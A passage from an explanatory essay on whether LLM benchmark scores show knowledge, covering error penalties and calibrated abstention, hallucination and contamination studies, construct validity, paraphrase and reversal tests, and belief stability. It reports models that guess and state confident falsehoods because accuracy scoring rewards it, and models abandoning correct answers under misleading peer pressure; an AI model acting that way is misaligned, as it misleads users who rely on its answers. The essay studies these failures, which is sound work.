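which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points and 90% means 9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but this looks like a slip.) Plain accuracy amounts to a threshold of zero. Wrong answers then cost nothing, so a guess is worth making however unlikely it is to be right.

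Penalising wrong answers can reverse a ranking. For example, two models might each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first says "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. By accuracy, the second scores higher, 70% to 60%. With a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so the first model still has 60 points, but the second loses 90 for its 30 wrong answers and ends with −20.

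Error penalties are an old idea, and researchers had already used them in specialised tests of hallucination, the confident production of falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, and to state the threshold in the test, because an examinee who doesn't know the penalty can't work out when to abstain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, that grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

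A single penalty tests a model at only one level of caution. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), training with a fixed penalty teaches a model one trade-off between being accurate and answering often. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this by having the model state its confidence p and averaging the reward over every threshold t from 0 to 1. Multiplying the points by 1 − t keeps the penalties finite, so that a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. The model answers whenever t is below p. Adding up the rewards over those thresholds and doubling the result gives 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the model's real chance of being right is q, its expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q, so the model does best by reporting its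 confidence accurately.

Training of this kind seems to change behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

Penalties for wrong answers discourage a model from guessing when it is uncertain, but they don't stop it from relying on shortcuts when it is confident. If surnames predict birthplaces 95% of the time and the model's confidence matches this, it should answer from the surname at any threshold below 95%. Suzy, the lottery player, is a more extreme case, because her confidence that her ticket will lose would exceed any threshold a benchmark was likely to set.

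### Questions a model should decline

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) describes a test of 3,000 questions that models ought to find hard or impossible. The questions fall into four equal groups: invented people, places and ideas; events after the model's training data ended; obscure but true facts; and documents with the requested value removed. The researchers tested 14 models in August 2026, all without web access or the long reasoning that many current models produce before they answer. The results therefore don't cover the strongest systems as they are normally used.

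Their "epistemic honesty quotient" combines three numbers: the share of questions on which the model declines or hedges (weighted at 30%), the share on which it avoids a flat falsehood (45%), and how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy when it gives a flat answer (25%). The researchers chose these weights because they judged confident falsehoods to be the most harmful. Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, to 0.81 for Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet.

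The published rates also let us calculate plain accuracy and a penalised score that deducts one point for each wrong answer. The last column below shows the penalised score, which is the percentage of flat right answers minus the percentage of flat wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or hedged | Honesty quotient | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 10.3% | 16.0% | 73.7% | 0.81 | −5.7 |
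| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2.7% | 11.1% | 86.1% | 0.80 | −8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 10.3% | 32.3% | 57.4% | 0.59 | −22.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 49.7% | 37.6% | 0.48 | −37.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.9% | 63.1% | 28.0% | 0.41 | −54.2 |

GPT-4o gave the most correct answers of the 14 models, so it would rank first on accuracy. But it also answered half the questions wrongly, three times as often as Claude 5 Sonnet, and ranked eighth on the honesty quotient.

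A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score zero in the last column and beat every model. Its honesty quotient would be undefined, because it would give no answers whose confidence could be checked, but one correct and confident answer would give it a nearly perfect score. To tell a model that recognises its limits from one that declines too readily, researchers need similar questions that it ought to answer. Şenol and colleagues included such questions only for the documents. When they put the missing values back, the models answered correctly in 99.2% of cases, and in 95.8% of matched pairs they declined the impossible version and answered the possible one. The other three groups have no such control, so a model that refused every question about an unfamiliar institute would look honest whether or not the institute existed.

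The restored documents also served as a check on basic competence. GPT-5.4-mini answered all 259 questions about them correctly but came twelfth on the honesty quotient, so an inability to read off an answer can't explain its low score. But the check was deliberately easy, so it doesn't show that honesty is unrelated to more demanding abilities.

The weakest part of the study is the program that sorted the answers. Two people who classified a sample of 560 answers agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but the program's agreement with the final human labels was only 0.41. It missed many cases of declining or hedging, but fewer for Claude models than for others, which favoured Claude. The same four Claude models still came top of the sample with the human labels, so the broad ordering is more trustworthy than the scores.

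### Leaked questions

A model can also get an answer right because the test questions or answers were in its training data. This is called contamination, and it is hard to rule out for any benchmark that has been public for years. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) looked for contamination in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. They ran three experiments and tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

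In the first experiment, the researchers searched the web for 513 of the questions. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top search results along with the correct answer. By this standard, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. The rate was highest in philosophy, at 66.7%, but that was six of only nine questions. A question's presence on the web doesn't prove that it was in any model's training data. The researchers also didn't measure how much contamination raised accuracy. They estimated that it adds about 4 points by multiplying the accuracy by the contamination rate and an assumed factor of 0.4.

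In the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 other questions twice, once in different words and once with the key names replaced by descriptions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the versions with descriptions, a total drop of 7.0 points. (The same paper's breakdown by subject gives a drop of 11.5 points because it starts from a higher average for the originals.) Accuracy fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each.

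Reddy M and Karmakar attribute the drop to memorised wording, but it could have other causes. A question that describes a person without naming them requires an extra step, so it is harder even for someone who has never seen the original. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and scored 8.9 points higher on them than on the originals. The supposed match between the two experiments is also weak. None of the law or ethics questions come from the fifteen subjects the researchers list as most contaminated, and the humanities, which include ethics, had the lowest contamination rate of the four broad subject groups.

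In the third experiment, they hid part of each question and asked the models to restore it. In one version they hid a wrong option, reasoning that a model would be unlikely to reproduce its wording without having seen it. In the other they hid the longest word in the question. They flagged a question if a model restored the exact word or at least half of the wrong option. On average, they flagged 72.5% of questions.

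This figure can't be the share of answers the models had memorised, since it is higher than their accuracy on the original questions in the second experiment. It is also a poor estimate of how many questions they had seen, because language models learn by filling in missing words, and a long word in an exam question is often easy to predict from the rest. The models restored a wrong option word for word 14.2% of the time. This is better evidence of exposure, although wrong options can be predictable too, as when the others are "increases" and "stays the same".

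DeepSeek-R1 restored at least half of the hidden option 76.6% of the time but never restored one exactly. It scored only 29.2% on the original questions, barely above chance. Reddy M and Karmakar see this as a distinctive kind of memory, in which the model retains ideas but not their wording. A scoring fault seems at least as likely. R1 writes long chains of reasoning, and if the scoring program treated these as answers, it would find many overlapping words and no exact matches.

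Suppose that 13.8% of the questions are contaminated, and that a model with an accuracy of 74% got all of them right because of the leak. It would then have scored about 70% on the rest, so the leak could have added around 4 points to its total. That is enough to change the order of a close ranking, but it doesn't explain most of the score.

Contamination doesn't always mean the model lacks knowledge. A model that learned a fact about mitochondria from a leaked exam may know it as well as one that learned it from a textbook. If it learned only that the reply to a particular string of words is "C", it doesn't know the fact. In both cases the score is a poor guide to how the model will do on unseen questions, because a benchmark is supposed to be a sample from a much larger subject and the model was trained on that sample.

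### From a score to a property

Even if a benchmark had no leaked questions and penalised every guess, its users would still need a reason to call the result a measure of knowledge. Psychologists discuss this as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property its users say it measures.

Benchmark developers have often neglected to show that their benchmarks measure what they are meant to. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of the definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, although a score of 85% on 100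 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points from chance alone. Pairs of reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

Choosing convenient questions can change what a test measures without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that exam won't predict how the model handles large numbers.

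Researchers disagree about what makes a test valid. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of validity from psychology and defends one. His main example is reasoning, but the accounts also apply to knowledge.

Samuel Messick proposed the inferential account of validity in 1989, and Michael Kane later refined it. They held that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score, and that a conclusion is valid if evidence supports every assumption behind it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this account to machine learning by breaking a conclusion into steps and listing what each step requires.

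Inferring from a test score that a model knows 80% of authors' birthplaces takes three steps. First, to estimate the model's score on other authors, a researcher must show that the test questions were independent of the model, randomly sampled and numerous enough. Contamination violates the independence condition. Second, to extend the result to other tests of the same facts, the researcher must show that the model does similarly well on them. Third, to infer knowledge from right answers, the researcher must show that the test captures what is essential to knowing a birthplace. A model that guesses birthplaces from surnames could meet all the earlier conditions and fail this one.

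A benchmark score that doesn't support a researcher's full conclusion can sometimes support a weaker one. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a test of image recognition. When other researchers rebuilt it with new pictures, models did 11% to 14% worse but stayed in the same order. So ImageNet supports claims about which model is better, but not about how often a model will be right elsewhere. Rankings are less useful for establishing knowledge, because the top model may still be relying on habits.

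Freiesleben objects that the inferential account offers little help in deciding what the property is. This is a difficulty here because the account requires a researcher to justify the step from right answers to knowledge, and a reliabilist would expect a very different justification from someone who, like Nozick, requires the answer to track the truth.

**The nomological account.** Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a property like reasoning gets its meaning from a network of expected relations with other properties and with behaviour. A test is valid if its scores fit the network. Freiesleben starts from a theory of human abilities in which people who reason well should also tend to have good working memory, but reasoning shouldn't correlate with emotional intelligence. If a reasoning benchmark shows the opposite pattern, either the benchmark or the theory is wrong. We can't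 tell which from the data, though Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because methods for designing benchmarks are still immature.

For knowledge, researchers would have to write down the network of relationships they expect before looking at the scores. They might expect models with high factual accuracy to be right about what follows from their answers, to decline questions about invented people, and to be no more accurate about people with typical names than about others. GPT-4o's results would conflict with these expectations, since it gave more right answers than any other model in the study by Şenol and colleagues but also made up a great many. A defender of the accuracy score could reply that a person can know a lot and still bluff. Researchers would then have to revise the network, which would change what they mean by "knowledge".

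Kearns shows how researchers might quantify such a network. He took the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language problems, and looked for a few underlying abilities that would explain them. In a standard analysis, one dominant ability accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, but this ability rose with the size of the model, measured by its number of weights. Kearns suspects that it largely reflects size. When he included size in the analysis, he found several abilities instead of one dominant one, and he interprets them as skills such as simple counting and multi-step reasoning.

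This is a useful warning about correlations, but only a modest success in prediction. When Kearns used the abilities he proposed to predict scores on a task he had left out, the average error was lower than with an existing method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the tasks test reasoning, and he does not claim that the abilities cause the scores.

Model size is a particular problem for measuring knowledge. A larger model probably stores more facts and also picks up more cues, so records and habits may increase together. Scores on two factual benchmarks could then correlate strongly across thousands of models, as the nomological account requires, without showing how much of either score comes from recall. Researchers could better separate the two by including tests where records and habits lead to different answers, as Poerner and colleagues did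 with questions about French speakers who had foreign-sounding names.

On the causal account, which Denny Borsboom and colleagues defended in 2004, a test measures a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Borsboom says correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size". He also doubts that a nomological network (the set of laws linking a property to other properties and to observations) can single out one property, since several might occupy the same place in it.

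Freiesleben thinks this asks too much of research on language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to contain reasoning as an internal attribute, and researchers who study the inner workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as a particular city or addition. He adds that if causes of the kind Borsboom wants exist, they will produce correlations, so checking for correlations is a sensible start. If they don't exist, the correlations still give some reason to describe models in terms from human psychology.

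His objection is stronger for reasoning than for knowledge of individual facts. If a model had stored where Astrid Lindgren was born, one would expect to find a narrow mechanism, because the record itself is narrow. For the answer "Sweden", the causal account would require that such a record exists and that the model's answer depends on it rather than on her surname. For a whole benchmark, it would require that one model scores higher than another because it has more of these records. Neither scores nor the correlations between them can establish this much larger claim.

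## Do answers that survive rephrasing and follow-up questions show knowledge?

One way to check a right answer is to rephrase the question. Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly in five different wordings. If it picked at random each time, the probability of this would be (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation for five right answers to that question, though a model that guessed on 10,000 questions would still get all five wordings right on about ten of them.

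The calculation treats the five guesses as independent, but a habit such as guessing birthplaces from surnames gives the same answer every time, because every wording contains the name. Five independent guesses, each with a 70% chance of being right, would all be right for only 17% of authors (0.7⁵). If the surname habit is right for 70% of authors, the model gets all five answers right for that same 70%, so the stricter test removes none of those correct guesses.

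### Asking the same thing in other words

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, added paraphrases to the questions in the LAMA benchmark, for a total of 328 wordings covering 38 kinds of fact. A consistent model would complete "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on" with the same television network. The researchers limited the models to the possible answers for each kind of fact and measured consistency on the 31 kinds where each question has one right answer.

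For each fact, consistency is the share of all possible pairs of wordings in which the model gives the same answer, right or wrong. Nine wordings make 36 pairs, so if eight wordings produce "Showtime" and one produces "HBO", 28 pairs agree and the score is 78%. A stricter score counts a fact only if every wording produces the right answer, so this fact would score zero.

The larger version of BERT got 48.1% of the facts right in LAMA's original wording, but only 29.5% right in every wording. Its consistency was 61.1%. The researchers also scored a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that kind of fact, whatever the question is about. Because its answer never changes with the wording, it was 100% consistent and got 23.1% of the facts right both in the original wording and in every wording. The larger version of RoBERTa, another model of the period, got slightly fewer right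 in every wording (22.5%). Rewording is better at exposing an answer tied to one string of words, such as a leaked test item, than at exposing a procedure that ignores most of the question.

These models are now outdated, and so are two follow-up studies. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extended the test to 45 more languages and reported much more inconsistency outside English. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) compared versions of RoBERTa trained on between 1 million and about 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy and consistency rose together, but as with larger models, the cause could be better cues as well as more stored facts.

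### Reversed questions

A harder test is to ask the model about something that follows from its answer. Fierro and colleagues did this when they asked Llama whether mammals lay eggs, but an implied fact can be much closer to the original. For example, if Ada Holm is a composer's sister, it follows without further information that the composer is Ada Holm's sibling. Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", which they called the reversal curse.

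The failure is weaker evidence against knowledge than it seems. A model that names Ada Holm as an obscure composer's sister has probably stored the answer, since no surface cue would lead it to her name. This is so even if it can't name the composer when given her name. People have one-way memories too. Many language learners can translate foreign words that they couldn't produce themselves. Under Sartwell's definition, which requires belief in everything that follows from a claim, the model doesn't know who the composer's sister is. Nozick's conditionals concern only the answer about the sister, so they could still hold.

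Later models were trained on far more text, and text about well-known people usually states their relationships in both directions. A model that answers both questions may therefore have learned each direction separately, so its success doesn't show that it can infer one from the other. To test that, a researcher needs facts that the training text states in only one direction, which usually means inventing facts and training the model on them.

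### Defining a concept and then using it

Follow-up questions can also test whether a model can apply what it has just stated. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and it did so correctly. When they asked it to write in that scheme, it failed to produce rhyming words, and seemed to recognise that its words didn't rhyme. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

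"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" starts its argument from exams for people. An exam contains a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a concept, and it works because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch the mistake. The paper defines an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels each possible definition or example as valid or invalid, and only one interpretation is correct. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that no person with a mistaken interpretation would answer entirely correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if it passes the keystone but its interpretation is still incorrect.

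Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people are valid tests of models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the same ways as people, and in all of those ways. Strictly, it would be enough for models to have no misunderstandings that people can't have. If models can misunderstand concepts in other ways, even a brand-new exam would be flawed, so this worry is different from contamination.

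The researchers counted a "potemkin" when a model defined a concept correctly but then failed to use it correctly. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to use each concept they had defined correctly, by deciding whether an example fitted it, writing an example under given constraints, or editing something so that it did or didn't fit. They got about 28% of the classifications wrong, and 40% of both the writing and editing tasks. The reported "potemkin rate" for classification is higher, at 0.55, because a coin toss would get half of those questions right and the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would stand for chance. The reported rates for writing and editing are both 0.40.

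A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects to the doubling and halves the figures for all three tasks to undo it. But according to the study, only the classification figures were doubled, so the post's 20% error rate for writing and editing is too low.

Its other, more serious objection is that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and Mancoridis and colleagues had no human comparison group to show how often. They respond to the worry that their tasks were too hard by giving examples of errors that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. These examples don't answer the objection, because the relevant comparison is with people who can recite the definition, whether or not they understand it. If such people also failed 28% of the classifications, a definition wouldn't be a keystone even for humans. The researchers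 also tried a stricter keystone, which required a model to classify several examples correctly as well, but performance on further examples improved only modestly.

The researchers also tested whether the models agreed with themselves. They had each model write an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether what it had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, did so in under 2% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 2%. These percentages are again half the study's reported scores, which double the raw rates. The gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models suggests that some of this incoherence was specific to a generation of models rather than inherent to language models.

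A second automatic test was less encouraging. Each model answered a question from MMLU, wrote five related ones, answered those and then graded its own answers. Claude once wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked the answer wrong. The grades were wrong 31% of the time on average, and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since either the answer or the grade must be mistaken. But they also asked the models to write slightly incorrect answers for grading. A model that accidentally wrote a correct one would count as misunderstanding the concept, even though it had only failed to follow an instruction.

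The study covers concepts and explicitly excludes single facts, such as the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth. A model that can define a slant rhyme but can't recognise one may still know the definition, though it lacks the ability that a definition is supposed to indicate.

A related problem appears in models from 2026. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 69 falsified definitions that every model in the study accepted. With reasoning switched on, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 accepted one that omitted an important condition, even though it stated that condition in its reasoning. This looks more like carelessness than ignorance, as when a reader mentally corrects a typo without noticing it. The paper acknowledges that people would also find such subtleties hard to spot.

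### Asking about neighbouring facts

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, proposed judging an answer by how much the model knows about closely related matters. Language models choose words with some randomness, so a common measure of confidence, self-consistency, is the share of repeated attempts at one question that give the same answer. They found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, a model from Alibaba, got right in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading material to the prompt, its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. For example, it always answered that Marcelo Viana was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until other speakers in the conversation agreed that it was Jacob Palis.

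They built a set of 2,000 facts that don't change over time and had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, propose related questions for each. Some ask for facts that the answer presupposes or implies, and others for facts on the same theme. After checks that included expert review, each fact had about eight neighbours. The score is

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p is the share of attempts at the original question that are right, and p₁ to pₘ are the same shares for its m neighbours. If a model always gets the original and seven of eight neighbours right, and the eighth half the time, S is 0.92. If it never gets the eighth right, S falls to zero, so as written the formula is very severe on a single gap.

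Xu and colleagues then took only the facts that a model got right on every attempt and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. They applied two kinds of pressure. In one, other AI agents gave a wrong answer or discussed a plausible rival to the right one. In the other, the same kind of material appeared in a source such as a blog or an academic paper. The table shows how far accuracy fell when the models answered directly.

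| Model | Peers, low score | Peers, high score | Sources, low score | Sources, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% | 20.5% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 22.6% | 11.3% | 22.1% | 12.3% |
| OLMo2-32B | 28.3% | 18.7% | 19.3% | 11.8% |

The differences are consistent and fairly large, so the score predicts resistance among answers with equal self-consistency. However, it may not predict resistance better than every measure of confidence. A model that gives the right answer with 95% probability has a 21% chance of producing it 30 times in a row, so the model may have been less certain of some low-scoring answers. A finer measure, such as the probability the model assigns to its answer, might account for part of the gap.

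Another difficulty is that Xu and colleagues derive neighbours from the correct answer, so the questions for the mathematical union example would be about Viana. This makes sense when the answer is an obscure person. But the answer for Lindgren's birthplace is Sweden, and a model that guessed it from her surname could still answer many questions about Sweden. To detect such guessing, a researcher would have to ask about Lindgren instead, for instance where she went to school, and even then a model could guess a typical Swedish answer.

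It is also sometimes sensible to reconsider an answer under pressure, as when six colleagues all contradict you about the vice-presidency of a mathematical union. The experiment is more telling when the other agents say only true things about the wrong person, because nothing they say is a reason to change the answer. Even then, a model can keep its answer without knowing it. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on 100 facts it had got wrong, teaching it to keep its answer whatever else the prompt contained. Its accuracy under pressure averaged 60.6%, against 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. They warn that the same technique could entrench false information. Nozick's citizen, who still believes the dictator is dead because he missed the denials, was in a similar position, and shielding him from more reports would not have made his belief better founded.

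### Belief stability

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure something similar from inside the model. They start from the idea that a model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which would make its belief about Oslo more fragile than its belief about Paris.

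They train probes to classify a model's internal representation of a statement as true, false or neither. ("Neither" covers statements about invented places and drugs.) A statement that the probe labels true counts as a belief. To see whether belief P survives alongside another statement x, they give the model the sentence "Given x, P" and use a second probe to estimate the probability of P. The stability of P is then

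γ(P) = the share of statements x for which Pr(P given x) stays above t.

Here x ranges over every other statement that the model doesn't reject, and t is the lowest probability of any statement that counts as a belief. A stability of 0.88 means that the belief survived 88% of these additions. The typical average was 0.88 for statements about which country a city is in, 0.74 for definitions of words, and 0.71 for statements about what drugs treat.

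Dies and colleagues tested 12 models with between 3 and 72 billion weights. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. To see whether stability also showed up in behaviour, they paired beliefs of nearly equal probability and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. They measured how far the model's probability for its original answer moved on average at each challenge. It moved more for the less stable belief in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

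The effects were small, however. The median difference was between 1 and 3 percentage points, depending on the subject. The 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations and was entirely negative in one. The measure also counts movement in either direction, so a model that became more confident when challenged would look as unstable as one that became less confident. Stability adds something beyond confidence here, but much less than Xu and colleagues' score appears to. This comparison is limited because the two studies used different models, facts and kinds of pressure. Dies and colleagues describe stability as a property of a set of beliefs, not a target for training, since a false belief that resisted all evidence would be perfectly stable.

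### Whose belief?

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation (KaBLE), a benchmark of 13,000 questions built from 500 true statements and 500 false ones. In a typical task, the user writes "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" and the right answer is always yes. The tested models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 92.1% of these right when p was true but only 54.4% when it was false.

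This tests whether a model can keep track of what a speaker believes, not whether the model knows p. A system with no information about p could score 100% by reading the first sentence. When p is false, a model may even answer "no" because it has recognised that p is false. One of KaBLE's thirteen tasks does ask "Is it true that p?", but that is an ordinary factual question with the same limits as any other.

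Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, showed in August how much the results depend on the verb. They replaced "I believe" with 17 other expressions and tested ten open-weight models. The models scored 28 points higher on true claims than on false ones with "believe", 50 points higher with "vaguely remember", and 14 points lower with "seriously doubt".

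Nguyen and Salim trace the errors to what they call task confusion. When asked whether the speaker believes p, the models often check whether p is true. On false claims, responses whose written reasoning did this were correct 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for other responses. To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction forbidding it. Accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four verbs including "believe" and "think". Requiring fact-checking lowered accuracy to 37.2%.

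A model can have good reason to answer differently when the verb changes. Many philosophers hold that nobody can remember that p unless p is true, so a model that answers "no" to "Do I vaguely remember that p?" could be taking the verb strictly. This can't explain the 49-point gap for "am certain", since people are often certain of falsehoods. Still, researchers need to check that the new wording means the same thing before they count a changed answer as wording dependence.

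### How much failure is compatible with knowing?

People also contradict themselves, forget names they know well and misread exam questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies Chomsky's distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity is used on a particular occasion. A child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs may still fail a test of that understanding because the wording of the question confuses her. Experimenters also tend to give people instructions and practice trials that they don't give models, so comparisons between the two are often unfair.

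The distinction can excuse too much if any wrong answer counts as a slip in performance. One safeguard is to check what fixes the failure. An instruction not to fact-check gives a model no information about what the speaker believes, so the improvement that Nguyen and Salim found is good evidence that the models could already do the task. Improvement after a hint that contained the answer would not be evidence of that ability.

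How a model fails also matters. Someone who blanks on a colleague's name three times out of ten still knows the name, but we would hesitate to say so if she confidently used a different name those three times. Consistency measures miss this difference if they treat giving no answer the same as giving a different answer. Xu and colleagues recorded refusals separately and found that, under pressure, the reasoning version of Qwen3 tended to decline questions with low neighbourhood scores, while the other models kept answering them.

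The philosophical accounts differ widely on how consistent a model's answers must be to count as knowledge. Suppose a model gives the right answer, "Sweden", in seven wordings out of ten and "Norway" in the other three. Sartwell's strict definition rules out knowledge here because the answers contradict each other, and so does the predictive definition if the threshold is 95%. Nozick's adherence condition probably rules it out too, because a slightly reworded question is a situation very close to the actual one. A simple reliabilist might count the seven right answers as knowledge, since the theory only requires the process behind them to be right well over half the time, and 70% could qualify.

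## Does the answer change when the facts change?

Rewording a question does not change the right answer, so a model that guesses "Sweden" from Astrid Lindgren's surname will still be right. A counterfactual test changes the facts or the problem so that the right answer changes, then checks whether the model's answer changes to match. Of all behavioural tests, it comes closest to Nozick's first condition, that a person who knows p would not believe p if it were false. How close it comes depends on what the researcher changes.

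### Problems, evidence and training text

A researcher can most easily change the problem in the prompt, for example by replacing 42 × 17 with 43 × 17. This gives the model a neighbouring question without changing any fact, so it tests safety in its wider sense rather than truth-sensitivity.

A researcher can also change the evidence, for example by adding a passage to the prompt that gives Lindgren's birthplace as Copenhagen. But a changed answer would not show what the original answer was based on.

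Changing the training text comes closest to what Nozick had in mind, because a model's record of a birthplace depends on what people wrote. The fact affects the writing, and the writing affects the model's answer. Training a model on documents that give Lindgren's birthplace as Copenhagen tests only the second link. For the first, we have to assume that biographers would have noticed if she had been born in Denmark, which seems safe for a famous author and less safe for a minor actor. The experiment also changes the text without changing the fact, whereas Nozick imagined the text changing because the fact did, so a model that follows the new text ends up with a false belief.

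### New numbers and new rules

Suppose a model solves a share s of the problems on a test by a method that works for any numbers, and gets a further share r right only because it has seen those exact problems. Its accuracy is s + r on the original problems and s on new versions of them, so the drop equals r. Most tests that alter problems rely on this reasoning, which holds only if the new versions are no harder than the originals.

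Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the rules of eleven tasks but kept the procedure for solving them the same. One task was addition in other number bases. In base nine, where the digits run from 0 to 8, 36 + 45 makes 82 instead of 81. Other tasks involved chess with the knights and bishops swapped, guitars with altered tuning, and a version of the programming language Python that numbers list positions from one instead of zero. GPT-4 and three other models of the time beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently and substantially worse than on the familiar versions.

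A model might fail such a task because it has ignored the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked a much simpler question that depended on the rule, such as which number follows a given one in base nine. A model that answers that 10 comes after 8 has at least taken the change into account. But the original task may still be harder in base nine than in base ten. An accountant would make more mistakes in base nine too, and that wouldn't show that she doesn't know what 36 and 45 add up to. Wu and colleagues drew the more modest conclusion that the models had some general skill and also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual rules.

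In a better-known study, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) drew a stronger conclusion. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template with gaps for the names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways, which gave them 50 new tests of 100 problems each. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new tests than on the original problems, though the drop for GPT-4o was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied between the new tests, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B, a small Google model. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

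In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the main experiment with 20 of the models. The 50 versions of a problem are not independent, since a template that is hard in one version tends to be hard in the others. Once Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, only eight models showed a statistically significant change. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had chosen the ranges to match. Controlling for the size of the numbers removed the effect in four of the eight models. Five of the eight also showed no significant drop in any of four alternative formats for the worked examples in the prompt.

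So the drop that looked like r was partly a difference in difficulty. Difficulty may not explain all of it, because a test built on 100 problems can easily miss a modest effect, and a model that fails when the numbers get larger may lack a general method. Długosz and colleagues also left out the original study's most dramatic result, a fall in accuracy of up to 65% when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't. An irrelevant clause leaves the right answer unchanged, though, so a model that changes its answer is showing something closer to wording dependence than a failure to follow the facts.

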